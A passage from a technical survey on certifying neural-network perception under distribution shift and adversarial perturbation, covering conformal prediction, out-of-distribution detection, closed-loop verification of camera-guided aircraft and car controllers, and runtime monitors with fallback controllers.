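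*e + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)·√(2 − ρ²)·√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e).*

This method requires no information about the network except its error rate on a sample from the old distribution, corrected for sample size. Weber and colleagues could therefore apply it to EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier, at 99% confidence.

The table compares the two bounds for a network with a 2% error rate.

| Shift | Bound from total variation | Bound from Hellinger distance | Actual worst case |
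|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians go from 10% to 20% of frames | 12% (distance 0.10) | 7.8% (distance 0.10) | 4% |
| 5% of frames are of an entirely new kind | 7% (distance 0.05) | 12.9% (distance 0.16) | 6.9% |
| A new camera slightly alters every frame | None (distance up to 1) | None (distance up to 1) | Unknown |

In the first row, the pedestrians look the same as before. If all the original errors were on pedestrians, the network mislabelled a fifth of them, and doubling the number of pedestrians raises the error rate to 4%. Both bounds are higher than 4% because they also cover every other shift of the same size.

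The last row is more worrying because both distances compare how often each exact image occurs. If the new camera never produces an image the old one could have produced, both distances are 1, even if no human could see the difference.

The Wasserstein distance handles this case better, because it depends on how far the images have to move on average. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines it with a certified limit L on how fast the network's loss can change:

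*new average loss ≤ old average loss + L · distance.*

With L = 1, an old loss of 0.05 and an average ℓ2 movement of 0.1, the new loss is at most 0.15. Under the usual logarithmic loss, each misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.69, so at most 22% of inputs can be misclassified. But 0.1 is a tiny movement for a photograph. Brightening a 224 by 224 image by a single step moves it 1.5, and at that distance the bound allows every input to be misclassified.

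Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train networks to do better on this measure. Their method imagines an adversary who may move any image x to a new position z but pays γ for each unit of squared distance. If the average squared movement is at most ρ, then, apart from sampling error,

*worst average loss ≤ γρ + average over x of max_z [loss(z) − γ‖z − x‖²].*

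When γ is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss, the expression in brackets has a single peak, so gradient ascent reliably finds the maximum. This requires smooth activation functions in place of ReLU. A large γ also corresponds to a small amount of robustness. Training took five to ten times as long as usual, but the network still classified at least 99% of ordinary test digits correctly.

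The published certificates are weaker than they look. The curves omit the term for sampling error, and the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training digits. Sinha and colleagues themselves warn that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

### How would anyone know the distance?

All of these bounds take the size of the shift as given. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes a "known budget" for the shift in its problem statement.

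Engineers can sometimes measure the Hellinger distance between the training distribution and the new one. If only the class frequencies change, they can calculate it by counting, for example, the pedestrians in a new city. If the images themselves change, Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the distance from data is largely an open problem.

The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate for a different reason. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the distance between a sample of N examples and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the distance takes 1,024 times as much data. With the 3,072 values of a small colour image, it would take 2³⁰⁷² times as much. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than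 that, but probably still in too many for an accurate estimate to be practical.

A measured rise in the error rate gives a minimum for the total variation distance. The error rate was 22.9 percentage points higher at the new hospital, so the distance was at least 0.229. A developer who had guessed a distance of 0.05 would have promised an error rate of at most 11.8%, but the actual rate was 29.7%.

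But anyone who has labelled enough images at the new hospital to discover this no longer needs the bound, because about 300 independently drawn, labelled images are enough to estimate an error rate near 30% to within five points, with no assumption about the distance. The bounds seem more useful for working out how large a shift a network can tolerate. If a specification allows 10% errors and the network currently makes 2%, it will still meet the specification under any shift with a total variation distance of up to 0.08. Engineers can then discuss whether a larger shift is plausible.

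### If the shift is known

Knowing how the inputs have changed allows much more precise corrections. For a classifier, conformal prediction returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It scores how poorly each label fits the image and includes every label whose score is below a threshold calibrated on held-out data.

A calibration set might contain 900 daytime and 100 night-time images, with a threshold that covers 95% of the day images and 45% of the night images, or 90% overall. If half the images in deployment are taken at night, coverage falls to 70%, although neither kind of image has changed.

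*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects this by weighting each calibration score by the likelihood ratio

*w(x) = how common x is in use / how common x was in calibration.*

Here w is 5 for night images and 5/9 for day images. Night images therefore make up half of the total weight, and the threshold has to rise until the weighted coverage is 90%, perhaps with 98% by day and 82% at night. The new image's own weight is also included in the total. If that weight is more than a tenth of the total, the method returns every label, so users can at least see that evidence is lacking.

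Weighting makes the result less reliable, because a few scores count for much more than the rest. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) mentions a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

*(Σw)² / Σw².*

For the example, this gives 360, so the 1,000 scores are worth about as much as 360 unweighted ones. Guarantees for one particular calibration set can be much weaker than this rule of thumb suggests. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the ratio is 21 in one small region and about 0.99 elsewhere. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is as weak as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, while the rule of thumb suggests that the effective sample size falls by less than a third. The paper derives sharper bounds for such cases.

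The weights restore the guarantee only under two conditions. The correct label for a given image must not have changed, which excludes the problem of the green 7. And, as *KMM-CP* (2026) stresses, the calibration data must cover everything that can occur in use. If there were no night images in the calibration set, no weight could make up for them. (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives matching weights for label shift, where class frequencies change but the images within each class don't.)

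Developers also have to estimate the ratio. They can train a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If it assigns an image a probability q of being new, the estimated ratio is q/(1 − q), so q = 5/6 gives the weight of 5 for a night image. With photographs, this classifier may separate the two sets too well. If a new scanner leaves a faint pattern in every image, q is close to 1 for all new images and close to 0 for all old ones. The calibration data then don't cover the new images, so the weighted guarantee no longer applies.

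Another option is to test the new inputs before relying on a guarantee, rather than assume that it applies. The learning method in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) compares the moments of the new sample (averages of products of input values) with those of the training distribution. Its error bound applies if they match. However, the number of moments grows quickly with input size, and even a small colour image has about 4.7 million pairwise products alone. Also, no test of unlabelled inputs can detect a change in the correct answers.

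In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès avoided assumptions about the shift by adjusting the threshold after every example, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a success. This keeps the long-run coverage near the target, but it requires the correct label soon after each prediction. Coverage can also be near the target in the long run despite a run of misses when conditions change, such as in the first fog of the year.

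### Prediction sets with a safety margin

If the ratio is unknown but the shift has a known limit, a developer can widen the prediction sets in advance. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow a share ρ of the examples to change arbitrarily and the scores of the rest to move by up to ε. They prove that, for 90% coverage, the worst-case threshold is

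*the (90% + ρ) point of the old scores, plus ε.*

With ε = 0, this covers a shift of total variation distance ρ. There is also a small correction for the size of the calibration set.

In the experiments, a label's score is the negative logarithm of its probability. If ρ is 0.02 and the 92nd percentile of the scores is 2.3, the set without the second margin, ε, contains every label with a probability of at least 10%, so it has at most ten labels. Setting ε to 1 lowers the cutoff to 3.7%, which allows up to 27 labels. Setting it to 2 allows up to 73.

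Once ρ reaches 0.1, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage, because all the changed examples could have arbitrarily bad scores. The tumour network's shift had a total variation distance of at least 0.229, so a method that guarantees this coverage using total variation alone would have to return both "tumour" and "no tumour" for every image.

Aolaritei and colleagues also tested their method on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from cameras in new places. Ordinary conformal prediction missed the 90% coverage target. Their method reached it with suitable values of ε and ρ, and its prediction sets contained about 7 of the 182 possible classes each, which could still be useful to a biologist. However, the researchers found those values by measuring coverage on the labelled test images. Nobody would know which values to use at a new site without labels,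 and the researchers leave automatic estimation to future work.

*Robust Validation* (2020), an earlier method, has the same gap. It builds prediction sets that cover all distributions near the original one, but describes its estimate of the plausible amount of shift as heuristic. If the estimate is too low, the sets no longer guarantee the promised coverage, and if it is too high, they are larger than necessary.

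Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, give up some coverage to get smaller prediction sets. Their training method makes the scores on old and new data more alike. Across six datasets, it reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to as little as 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. This is a sensible compromise for many uses, but the remaining gap is a shortfall, which matters to a developer who needs 90% coverage.

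### When an attacker causes the shift

An attacker can sharply reduce the coverage of prediction sets with changes to the input that are too small to see. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier whose prediction sets contained the correct label for 90% of clean images. Under attack, coverage fell to about 30%.

For adversarial attacks, the developer can at least state the size of the shift, which is the attack's radius δ. Gendler and colleagues combine conformal prediction with randomized smoothing. They average a label's score, which must lie between 0 and 1, over many noisy copies of the image, then apply Φ⁻¹, the function from the smoothing certificate. An attack of ℓ2 length δ can raise the result by at most δ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Raising the threshold by δ/σ therefore restores the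 guarantee for every attack within the radius.

For example, if δ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and the ordinary threshold is 1.0, the robust threshold is 1.5. When the score is one minus the label's probability, this lowers the average probability a label needs to be included in the set from 16% to about 7%. In the CIFAR-10 test, raising the threshold brought coverage back to the target and made the sets slightly larger.

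The proof assumes that the average over noisy copies is exact, but the experiments estimate it from a sample. Gendler and colleagues left a bound on that error to future work, and Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) developed the method further in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that allowing for sampling error separately in each class makes the prediction sets larger when there are many classes, such as ImageNet's 1,000. Its method produced smaller sets than an earlier robust method on every dataset tested.

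*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy per image. This works because coverage is already an average over images, so there is no need to know the exact average for any single one. If the sets contain the correct label for a share p of noisy clean images, an attack of length δ can reduce that share to no less than

*Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ).*

With δ/σ = 0.5, calibrating for 96.3% coverage on noisy clean images guarantees 90% coverage under attack. This requires far fewer noisy copies than the thousands used in an ordinary smoothing certificate, but the guarantee is weaker because it doesn't certify the result for any particular image.

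These methods still assume that the image resembled the training data before the attacker changed it. They do not protect against an attack on an image from a new hospital unless the margin covers both the change of hospital and the attack.

### Refusing unfamiliar images

A component can also reject an input instead of producing an output. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects those that score too high. The simplest detectors use the classifier's confidence and reject images for which no class has a high probability.

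A network's confidence can be badly misleading far from the training data. Along a straight line away from the origin, a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, so the gap between two classes' logits usually keeps growing. In a two-class network, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence. Ten times further out, the gap may be about 20, which gives close to 100% confidence on an input unlike anything in the training set.

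Developers can control how often a detector rejects familiar images because they have plenty to calibrate it on, but how often it misses outliers depends on which outliers it encounters. In 2023, OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, compared detectors on an ImageNet classifier. It measured the probability that a random outlier gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar image, which is 50% for guessing. For outliers very different from the training classes, the simple confidence score reached 85% and ASH, one of the best methods, reached 96%. For outliers similar to the training classes, they reached only 76% and 78%.

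When outliers are rare, even a decent detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of frames are outliers, and the detector catches 80% of them while rejecting 5% of familiar frames. Out of 10,000 frames, it rejects 80 outliers, misses 20 and wrongly rejects 495 familiar frames. About 86% of its alarms are false, and with a camera running at 30 frames a second, it would raise more than one false alarm every second.

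Detecting unfamiliar images also differs from detecting errors. A detector that flagged the new hospital's stain as unfamiliar could reject all of the hospital's images, including the 70% that the tumour network labelled correctly.

In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues asked whether a detector can in principle learn to perform well against every kind of outlier. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) extends that work. It contains a necessary condition for learnability, several impossibility theorems, and conditions under which learning is possible.

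Learning to detect unfamiliar images, or outliers, can be impossible when they overlap with familiar ones. For example, nearly black frames might make up 2% of familiar images and 10% of outliers. If half of all inputs are outliers, most black frames are outliers, and the detector should reject them. If only 1% of inputs are outliers, about 95% of black frames are familiar, and the detector should accept them. The training data contain no outliers, so the detector can't learn from them which case applies.

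*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of these negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. This definition lets the amount of training data needed depend on the problem, whereas the strict one requires a single amount to be enough for every possible problem. For example, a detector could accept an image only if it is within some distance of a training image, and shrink that distance as the training data grow. If there is a gap between familiar images and outliers, the detector eventually separates them, but a narrower gap requires more data. A developer who doesn't know the size of the gap therefore can't tell when there is enough data.

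If a network can refuse inputs, its error rate on the inputs it accepts can be certified, provided the inputs don't shift. *ShiftGuard* (2026) chooses a rule for which images to accept and guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the network mislabels at most 5% of accepted images. The observed rate was about 2%. The bound is loose because the method certifies 315 candidate rules at once, so each rule gets only 1/315 of the permitted 5% risk of a false guarantee. Certifying a 5% error rate would take 59 accepted images without an error for a single rule, but takes 171 for one of 315. The guarantee covers only clean images from the calibration source, not the shifted inputs that motivate refusal.

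### Certified detectors

Attackers can also target the detector. They can use its gradient to alter an outlier so that the detector accepts it, or to alter an ordinary image so that the detector flags it and the component rejects it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial images.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use interval bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the network's confidence over a whole ℓ∞ ball around an outlier. During training, they minimize this bound on example outliers. If the bound for a picture of a cat is 30% and a traffic-sign classifier rejects anything below 50%, no change within the ball can make the classifier accept the cat as a sign. The bounds were also useful for kinds of outlier that were absent from training.

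*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) separates the two jobs. A small certified network estimates the probability s that the image is familiar, and an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each of K classes. The combined probability of a class is

*s · (classifier's probability) + (1 − s)/K.*

If the certificate limits s to 0.2 over the whole ball, then with ten classes the combined confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, whatever the classifier outputs. Nobody has to verify the classifier, so it can be large and accurate.

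Both papers report little loss of accuracy, whereas certified training lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A plausible reason is that these detectors only have to separate familiar images from very different ones, so loose bounds can be enough. Outliers that resemble the training classes are much harder to certify because they require tighter bounds.

The certificates stop an attacker from making a certified outlier look familiar, but not from making a real stop sign look unfamiliar. Each certificate also covers only one outlier that somebody has already identified. The share of outliers certified in a test set predicts the share that can be certified in use only if future outliers come from the same source, an assumption that detectors were supposed to make unnecessary.

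## When does a guarantee for one component protect the whole system?

The guarantees so far cover one network at a time. In a car, a camera frame may pass through a restoration network, a perception network and a controller before the brakes respond. The car's motion then changes the next frame. An error that is harmless in one component can grow in the next, or build up over many frames.

### Multiplying the constants

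Suppose a classifier keeps its label under every change to the restored image with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5, and the restorer in front of it has a Lipschitz constant of 20. A change of length δ in the camera frame moves the restored image by at most 20δ, so the label is safe as long as

*20δ ≤ 0.5, which means δ ≤ 0.025.*

This is about 6/255. The classifier's certificate has to be for the restored image it receives, because a certificate for the clean photograph may not cover the restorer's output.

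The product can be far too conservative, as it can for the layers of a single network. Suppose an "image" has only two values, u and v, and a restorer returns u and 20v. If the classifier uses only u, the pair tolerates changes of up to 0.5. If it uses only v, a change of just over 0.025 can flip the label. The classifier's radius and the restorer's Lipschitz constant are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only these two numbers can certify more than 0.025.

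A verifier that treats the two networks as one can distinguish these cases, but the problem becomes larger because a restoration network outputs a whole image and adds many neurons. Joint verification is most useful when both networks are small and the restorer mainly magnifies patterns that the classifier ignores. Ladner and colleagues describe the specification format released in 2026, which lets a single property refer to several networks, unlike the old format. For large networks, smoothing the whole chain is more practical, because it needs no Lipschitz constant.

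Some stages have no finite Lipschitz constant. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) examines a landing system in which a network finds the four corners of the runway and a geometric solver uses them to compute the aircraft's position. Before the solver runs, a selection step keeps the detection with the highest confidence. If two candidate runways have confidences of 0.80 and 0.79, a tiny change to the image can reverse their ranking and make the estimated position jump.

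Theau and Ducoffe's product bound therefore assumes that the selected detection never changes and that the corners never reach an arrangement where the solver becomes unstable. They use the bound to justify a search for the worst combination of camera roll and contrast. The search discarded over 80% of the search space within ten rounds, but this doesn't prove that the discarded part is safe, because the search converges only in the limit.

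Ordinary errors also grow along the chain. On 1,000 undisturbed images, the solver's median position error was about 70 m when it received the exact corners and 201 m when it received the network's corners.

### Restoring an image before detecting objects

Restoration should help a detector in fog or darkness, and it helps a great deal on simulated fog. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors with and without a restorer in front, and a detector that learns restoration as a second task during training. The table gives the YOLOv10 detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes missed objects and false detections.

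| Test images | Detector alone | Restorer, then detector | Detector that also learned restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated haze | 50.5 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| Real haze | 42.6 | 46.1 | 49.2 |
| Simulated darkness | 62.1 | 66.3 | 70.6 |
| Real darkness | 49.2 | 47.6 | 53.8 |

(The restorer is ConvIR for haze and Retinexformer for darkness.)

The 29-point gain on simulated haze shrinks to 3.5 points on real haze, and the restorer makes detection worse on real dark photographs. Zhao and colleagues tried two low-light restorers with two detectors and three training methods, and 11 of the 12 combinations did worse on real dark images than the detector alone, so an unlucky choice of network doesn't explain the result.

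Their explanation is that the detector magnifies the restorer's small errors. On hazy images, they measured how quickly each network's output changes with its input. The slope was between 1 and 3.5 for the restorer and almost ten times larger for the detector. They measured these slopes only at sample images, so the results show that magnification can happen but don't give an upper limit on the slope for use in a certificate.

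The slopes probably don't explain everything. Restoration helped on simulated darkness, where the detector was just as sensitive, so the difference between simulated and real darkness must matter too. Much of the combined detector's benefit may come simply from training on hazy images. With both of its new training terms removed, it still scored 46.0 on real haze, which is 3.4 points above the "detector alone" in the table and level with the restored pipeline.

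On real haze, adversarial training lowered the score of another detector, YOLOv8, from 49.3 to 40.8, while the new method raised it to 53.2. A sharper picture is not evidence of better detection, so a developer who adds a restorer should test the restorer and detector together on real degraded images and compare the results with those of the detector alone.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

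A controller's errors also affect its future inputs. If a perception network misjudges an aircraft's position, the aircraft turns, and the next image shows the runway from a different viewpoint. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) analysed such a loop for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing.

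Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The perception network estimates both from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and the controller sets the steering angle to

*φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,*

with p in metres and the angles in degrees. An aircraft that is 5 m off the centre line and pointing straight ahead steers back at 3.7°.

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, which extends 10 m to either side of the centre line, and that it moves towards the middle. They needed the set of images the camera could produce in each state, which nobody can write down. They therefore trained a generative network to stand in for the camera, the approach mentioned earlier for weather effects that have no formula. The network takes p, θ and two numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a dash of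 the centre line is in view.

The training data were 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The first generator had 2.76 million parameters and used layers that most verifiers could not handle. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a simpler network to imitate it. The simpler network has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 232,000 parameters. Joining it to the perception network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

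The proof divides the states into 128 × 128 cells, each about 0.17 m wide and 0.47° high. For every cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. The equations of motion then give the cells that the aircraft might enter next. To find the unsafe states, the program marks every cell beyond the runway's edge, then marks every cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked cell, and repeats this last step until it finds no more cells to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway.

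Almost all cells on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stayed unmarked. The exceptions were cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no time to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the aircraft reached a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stayed there.

### What the generator leaves out

As with generated rain, the proof covers only the images the generator can produce. Another version of the simplified generator produced only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof using it would not have covered any image that shows a dash.

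Katz and colleagues checked for such gaps by using a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. This is a good test of whether the generator learned its training data, but it can't detect what those data lack, such as rain, dusk or another airport. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after their first verification attempt, because the generator produced strange artefacts at the extremes. This seems reasonable, since it barely changed the distances to the training images, but it means they changed the specification after seeing results.

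In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the simplified generator had a root-mean-square error of 0.041 per pixel on images held out from training. Over 128 pixels, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 0.46. Adding a norm ball of roughly that size, as in the rain example, would cover many of the held-out images, but Katz and colleagues left combining generated images with noise to future work. Newer generators reduced the error to 0.037 with only 50,000 parameters and to 0.032 with 231,000.

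For landing, *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) instead uses camera geometry to calculate where the runway appears in the image and writes that calculation as part of the network. This removes the doubt about what a generator has learned. But Katz and colleagues point out that complicated real scenes often have no such exact formula.

### Errors that build up over time

Proofs about control loops tend to be loose because each step starts from the previous step's approximation. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, identified two causes of looseness in the taxiing proof. The proof combined the most extreme steering angle with the most extreme heading in a cell, even if no single state produces both. It also rounded the result outwards to whole cells after every step.

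Cai and colleagues instead analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together for two control steps at a time. The number of cells reachable from one starting cell after two steps fell from 55 to 25, and the region in which the aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 240.

Rounding kept Cai and colleagues from proving even one cell safe in their second system, an emergency brake, when they analysed one step at a time. The car's state is its distance from a stationary obstacle, up to 60 m, and its speed, up to 30 m/s, on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The controller acts 20 times a second. A car 60 m away and moving at under 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 cm per step, but it might cross into the next cell, so the proof has to include every position in that cell. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the proof can't rule out that the car has reached the obstacle, although it could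 have moved at most 1.5 m.

With three steps at a time, they proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe and found crashes from 3,463, leaving 3,868 undecided. When the controller acted only five times a second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, but the slower controller caused slightly more crashes, so a system that is easier to verify can be slightly worse.

In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell of the 20-per-second version, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes from the other 3,464. Most of the new proofs start from a collision and work backwards to show that the car can't reach the states that lead to it. The whole computation took 1,043 GPU-hours for a system with two state variables and 32 by 32 greyscale images.

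The car crashes in over a third of the grid cells, but the network causes few of these crashes. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By the same formula, the car is too fast and too close for any controller to avoid a crash in about 32% of the grid.

The colour version used a new generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions. It settled over 80% of the cells, but only after Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original distance estimator with a simpler one. In about ten GPU-hours, they could prove 120 cells with the simpler estimator, which had an average distance error of 0.38 m, and 10 with the original, which had an average error of 0.17 m. They acknowledge that nothing formally connects their generator to a real camera.

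### Dividing the proof in two

Analysing everything together soon becomes too expensive. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the work at the point where perception hands its result to the controller. It needs an assumption A about perception and a safety property P for the whole system:

*if perception satisfies A, and the rest of the system satisfies P whenever A holds, the whole system satisfies P.*

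*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this approach for systems that contain neural networks and named the choice of A as the main challenge. The taxiing controller gives an idea of what A might look like. Suppose perception is always accurate to within 0.5 m and 2°. The steering angle is then wrong by at most

*0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.25°.*

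A constant error of this size pushes the aircraft off the centre line until the controller's correction cancels it, at 1.25/0.74 ≈ 1.7 m. If the steering adjusts continuously and the angles stay small, an error that varies within the same limits can't push the aircraft much further. This calculation involves no images, so ordinary control theory is enough. Someone else can check whether the network is that accurate, and if the developer later replaces the network, only its accuracy needs checking again.

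The argument can easily become circular. The network may be accurate only near the centre line, while the aircraft stays near the centre line only if the network is accurate. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that the simplest assume-guarantee rule doesn't support circular reasoning. Arguing step by step avoids the problem here. The aircraft starts within a safe region, perception is accurate everywhere in that region, and one step with accurate perception keeps the aircraft inside it, so the aircraft stays inside at every later step.

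*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) tries to derive A automatically. It removes the network from the taxiing system and computes the weakest assumption that still keeps the aircraft safe, because a stronger one might rule out an adequate network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) addresses the risk that the two halves of the proof use slightly different versions of A. The engineer writes A once in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for training, for a neural network verifier and for a program that checks the proof about the rest of the system.

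The same division can work inside a network. In 2025, Hai Duong and colleagues cut large networks into consecutive parts and verified each part using an assumption about the one before it. This saves memory, but an assumption that is too loose makes the next part impossible to verify, so their method refines the assumptions as it goes.

### Checking perception against data

For a real camera, nobody can prove A over all possible images. A perception contract instead turns A into a requirement that can be tested. For each state, the contract gives a set that should contain every estimate the perception system might produce there, and the safety proof uses this set in place of the network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) says that researchers check the real system against its contract with data because that system depends on its surroundings in complicated ways.

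*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) builds contracts for an aircraft landing and a drone flying through gates. Its algorithm uses data and the safety requirement to find the conditions under which the contract leads to a safe landing. It can also find conditions that might break the guarantee, such as a low sun. Knowing these conditions seems more useful to an operator than knowing the average accuracy, since a pilot can avoid landing into a low sun.

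*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) uses a contract in the other direction, to infer from the perception system's output which states the vehicle might really be in. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* then bases the control action on the riskiest of those states. If the estimated distance to an obstacle is 30 m but the true distance could be anything from 24 to 33 m, the car brakes as if it were 24 m.

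Testing a contract on data makes the final guarantee statistical, even if the rest of the proof is rigorous. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent frames without a violation still allow a violation rate of 0.1% per frame. A one-minute approach at 20 frames a second has 1,200 frames, and adding up their rates gives a limit of 120% for the whole landing, which is useless. Testing whole landings is better. If 300 independent landings contain no violation, at most about 1% of landings from the same source will contain one.

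The requirement should also reflect what the next component needs. Object detectors are normally designed for high overlap (shared area divided by combined area) with the true box. A box that contains the whole runway but is 20% too wide and 20% too high has an overlap of only 69%, while one that cuts 5% off one side has 95%. The first box is still better for landing, because the position estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than three runway corners are visible. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) therefore counts a detection as robust only if the box contains the whole runway and the overlap is high enough.

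*VerifIoU* (2024) computes a deterministic bound on how far the overlap can fall when the image changes within a stated set. Its runway test used 40 synthetic images in clear weather at one airport, between 0.33 and 1.08 nautical miles from the runway, so the result is still far from a contract for a whole approach.

### A second sensor

Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. If a car brakes whenever either its camera or its laser scanner detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to cause a false stop. If the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle, fooling one is enough to hide a pedestrian, but causing a false stop requires fooling both.

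*COMMIT* (Zijian Huang et al., 2025) extended randomized smoothing to networks that merge camera and laser data, using a different amount of noise for each. In a driving simulator, it certified detectors against rotations and shifts, and networks using both sensors could get stronger certificates than networks using one. The certificate covers only those movements, so it doesn't help if heavy rain blinds both sensors.

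### A monitor and a simple fallback

Engineers can try to make a network's failures harmless instead of proving that it never fails. A monitor watches the system and, when something looks wrong, switches control to a simple fallback controller that engineers can fully verify. If the monitor, the switch and the fallback all work, the system is safe whatever the network does, so nobody has to verify the network.

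This works well when the monitor can measure the danger directly, for example with a speed sensor. For a camera, the monitor needs to know whether the network's answer is right, and as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, observe, complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to the network. They divide the available monitors by what they check:

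| Monitor | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Whether altitude, weather and similar conditions are within the design limits | Network errors in permitted conditions |
| Out-of-distribution | Whether the image differs from the training data | Errors on familiar-looking images |
| Model scope | Signs that this particular network is wrong | Errors that leave no such sign |

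Geometry can sometimes be used to partly check a network's estimate of where a runway's corners are in an image. The four corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation are only six numbers. Because there are two extra coordinates, corners that don't fit any possible view of the runway can be detected. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) mentions earlier checks of this kind and proposes monitoring the network's internal features as well. The geometric check would not detect an error if the network accurately found the corners of the wrong runway and that runway had the same shape as the right one.

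Developers have to show that the monitor catches dangerous errors, which requires a test set of actual failures. They should also look for causes that could make the network and the monitor fail together, such as dirt on a shared lens.

A guard has to act in time to protect the system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a guard that stops a taxiing aircraft after a set number of consecutive failed checks. With one check a second and a limit of three, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s rolls another 15 m before it starts to brake. If it points 10° away from the centre line, it drifts 2.6 m sideways in that time, and further while braking. The guard therefore can't keep the aircraft on the taxiway if it is heading toward an edge less than 2.6 m away.

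Waiting for several failures in a row reduces false alarms. If each check wrongly fails 5% of the time and the errors are independent, three in a row happen by chance about once in 8,000 tries. Errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent, though, because a shadow that confuses the network in one frame is usually still there in the next. The same problem affects models that represent the network by a table of error probabilities. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* includes one such table, in which the network correctly identifies one of three zones across the runway 96.2% of the time and another only 31.9% of the time. If the network's errors persist from frame to frame, a model that draws them independently can badly underestimate the risk.

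Finally, the fallback has to be safe to start from any state in which the switch might occur, and it can't rely on the information that has just failed. A taxiing aircraft can stop, provided no other aircraft is about to land on the same runway. An aircraft on final approach has to climb away, which requires enough speed, height and engine power, so the monitor must trigger the switch while the aircraft still has enough of all three.

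### What authorities ask for

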